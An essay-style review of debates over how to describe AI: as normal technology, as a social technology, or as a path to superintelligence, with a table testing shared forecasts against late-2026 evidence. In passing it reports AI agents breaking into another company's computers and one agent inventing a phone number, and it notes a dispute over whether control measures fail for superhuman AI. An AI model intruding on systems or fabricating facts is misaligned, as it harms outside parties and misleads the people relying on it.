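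Persuasion has published both Andrea Miotti's call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence and a reply that says a ban could lead to deaths. The reply points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses. This is a good objection to stopping AI progress in general, but it applies to a ban on superintelligence alone only if the vaccine requires superintelligence, since people could still use less capable AI to work on vaccines. The reply also argues that runaway self-improvement is a fallacy, in which case a ban on superintelligence alone would be pointless but would also give up very little.

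A cost-benefit analysis can't settle whether to restrict AI, because the result depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Suppose a restriction costs $1 million and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion. The restriction is worth $50 million to someone who puts the risk at 10%, but only $50,000 to someone who puts it at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but that AI catastrophes have no comparable record. They therefore prefer policies that do no harm if their own assumptions prove wrong, though by their own account open release of AI models doesn't meet that standard.

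People can also draw opposite policies from the same description. President Trump, Sinha reports, talks about "super intelligence" as a race to win, while Miotti wants to ban it. Conversely, *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal but tentatively accepts their policy conclusions. It argues that because AI isn't normal, the United States must not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

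### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe large models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and argue that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application, for example, is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgment of workers who rated the model's answers.

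Markets and bureaucracies also summarize what many people know. A buyer can tell from the price how scarce copper is without knowing why. Such summaries are useful because they leave things out, but the omissions can be dangerous. Before 2008, central banks watched a few economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take this further in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They want researchers to ask what each AI system leaves out and who benefits. To show how the two are connected, they use the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix poor grain into good grain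 until it only just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was cheating them. Farrell and Shalizi think people harmed by AI may have the same difficulty.

They apply these questions to government. AI can group thousands of public comments by theme, but it is poor at spotting the one comment that reports a new problem, which may be the most valuable one. AI would not necessarily give a dictator perfect control over officials. Chinese officials have long manipulated the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and they could manipulate the documents that an AI summarises. Officials also have to balance goals that have no common measure, such as military production and civilian needs in wartime, and no machine can calculate the correct balance.

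Farrell and Shalizi think that talk of AGI has already done damage by hiding these difficulties. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that the firings wouldn't matter because AGI would arrive in 2026.

Describing AI as a social technology supports policies that limit the power of whoever controls it. Farrell and colleagues warn that the few companies that own the large models could keep most of the gains from other people's work. Earlier social technologies became safer when people built institutions around them, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Those institutions came about only because people pushed for them over a long time.

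The description fits AI agents less well. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that making large models bigger wouldn't turn them into intelligent agents. Since then, AI agents have completed long projects and broken into another company's computers. Markets and bureaucracies also do great harm without having intentions, as Farrell and Shalizi could answer, but that doesn't help anyone work out how to stop an agent that is attacking a server.

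Farrell and Shalizi also want to move the debate away from whether AI will profoundly transform the human condition. That makes sense for someone studying how a welfare office uses chatbots. But if machines might soon do most work, the size of the change affects which problems are urgent. They decline to make predictions, so events can't easily prove them wrong.

### Objections to the words themselves

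Many people who accept much of the normal technology account dislike its name. Farrell collects several complaints in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter). Ethan Zuckerman worries that "normal" suggests AI behaves in ways people already understand from other technologies. Ben Recht calls "snake oil" and "normal technology" "ridiculous extremes" that leave out how strange computing is. Mounk objected that a change as large as electrification hardly seems normal. Jotwell's reviewer, however, considers the label clever and thinks it could become as well known as "surveillance capitalism".

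Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects instead that the word "normal" makes AI seem acceptable. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks whether AI has since started to work as advertised or people have just got used to false claims. She thinks "normal" places AI in a story where technology always leads to progress, which leaves people no choice but to go along. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America.

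Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it partly is, because Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines what happens to society. Her claim that AI still doesn't work as advertised is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, although the research on unreliable agents gives it some support. But she has found a gap in their account. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread, for instance by training workers to use it, and they offer much less to a school that would rather not use AI at all.

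In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan argues that the idea of superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it. By warning of a catastrophe, their leaders present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle the technology, which helps them raise enormous sums and avoid outside control. O'Sullivan considers a forecast that AGI is five to twenty years away ideal for this purpose, because it is close enough to justify investment now and distant enough to postpone accountability.

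O'Sullivan thinks that talk of extinction also distracts from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. He points out that a US executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. The British government set up a taskforce whose mandate centred on extreme, hypothetical risks.

O'Sullivan gives good reasons not to let AI companies decide who should guard the technology, but his argument about motives can't show whether the technology is dangerous, because a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. This warning is also older than the companies, since, as O'Sullivan says, Good was writing about self-improving machines in the 1960s. Many people who believe it want treaties that would stop the companies from building what they have promised investors.

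According to Sinha, the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) tries to separate what the two sides dispute from what they agree on. He divides the superintelligence account into three claims: AI will soon automate the research that improves it, this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and those machines will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of AI development as well as its speed and extent.

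Williams leans towards scepticism, partly because extraordinary predictions rarely come true. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the predicted change, not its direction. AI may improve itself more slowly than believers expect, superintelligence may be weaker and more uneven, and society may change more gradually. He also says he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so when societies decide what to do, sceptics should take seriously the possibility that the other side is right.

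His distinction works well for jobs and research, where Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over more and more tasks. It works less well for control, because they don't think AI is moving, even slowly, towards a machine that dominates people. They doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence makes sense.

People who agree about where AI is leading can still disagree about much of the policy, because that also depends on how soon the change comes. Governments could adjust schools and taxes gradually if machines were going to do most mental work in sixty years, but they would need a plan now if it were going to happen in six.

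### What the rival authors agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. The essay grew out of a workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Both groups accept that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI". They define this as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, but strong AGI would learn those new tasks better than they could.

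Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years, their account will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only by learning from use in the real world, which takes time. *AI 2027* holds that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, and that AI might stop being normal a little earlier, especially if it matches the best people at most jobs long before it matches them at nearly all.

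Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually, so whether they are wrong would depend on how quickly AI arrives as well as how capable it is.

The two groups agree on many policies. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They say nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agree that a rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Governments could therefore act on these points without deciding which description is right. But by May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on measures that both groups supported, such as transparency and auditing.

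Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what to do if AI becomes far more capable than people. They think controls other than alignment could help manage AI that isn't fully aligned with human intentions. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it argues that solving alignment is essential.

### How the shared predictions look in late 2026

Asterisk's joint essay contains several predictions about the next few years. Some have dates, while others apply to the whole period before strong AGI.

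| Shared prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Looks likely, since one model nearly exhausted METR's test of long tasks |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Plausible, since an agent that published an iPhone app also invented a phone number |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | On course, with no visible loss in total employment |
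| Before strong AGI, partial automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Unclear, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work on its own for long periods | Doubtful, since the best systems can finish some tasks that take a person a week |
| AI won't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Already in doubt |

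The first two predictions are only about what is possible, so they would be hard to prove wrong. The last is bolder, and the mathematics results of autumn 2026 put it in doubt about a year after the joint essay appeared. Whether it has failed depends on what "independently" means. People chose the problems for OpenAI's model and led Claude to a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but AI did most of the mathematics after that. AI has probably made independent discoveries in mathematics if that means finding the decisive steps without human help, but it's unclear whether it has if that also means choosing worthwhile questions.

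The prediction doesn't exclude mathematics, and it still has more than two years to run. A defender could reasonably say, though, that it was about sciences such as biology, where researchers have to collect new data.

Both groups made this prediction, so its failure would suggest that both underestimated how quickly AI would become good at some kinds of research, and wouldn't favour one group over the other. But the employment prediction has been correct so far, as expected under the normal technology account.

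### When experts expect AGI

When the joint essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. These dates were two to four years later than their forecasts when they published *AI 2027* that April, though the group has since moved its forecasts earlier again. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

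People who build AI tend to give the earliest dates. Leading developers say that by 2027 or 2028 they will have handed AI research over to machines and built a superintelligence, according to Asterisk's joint essay. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ partly because they define it differently. If AGI has to outperform good professionals in every office job, a single job that is hard for AI to master could delay it by years, and AI might take over its own research long before that. But *AI 2027* also uses a demanding definition, so most of its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor probably comes from different expectations about how fast AI will improve.

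Forecasters have been too cautious about AI before. Williams describes a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with a record of successful predictions. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. But benchmark scores have risen much faster than AI's measured effects on the economy, so someone who underestimates how well AI will do on the next test could still be right to expect people to outperform it in many jobs for decades.
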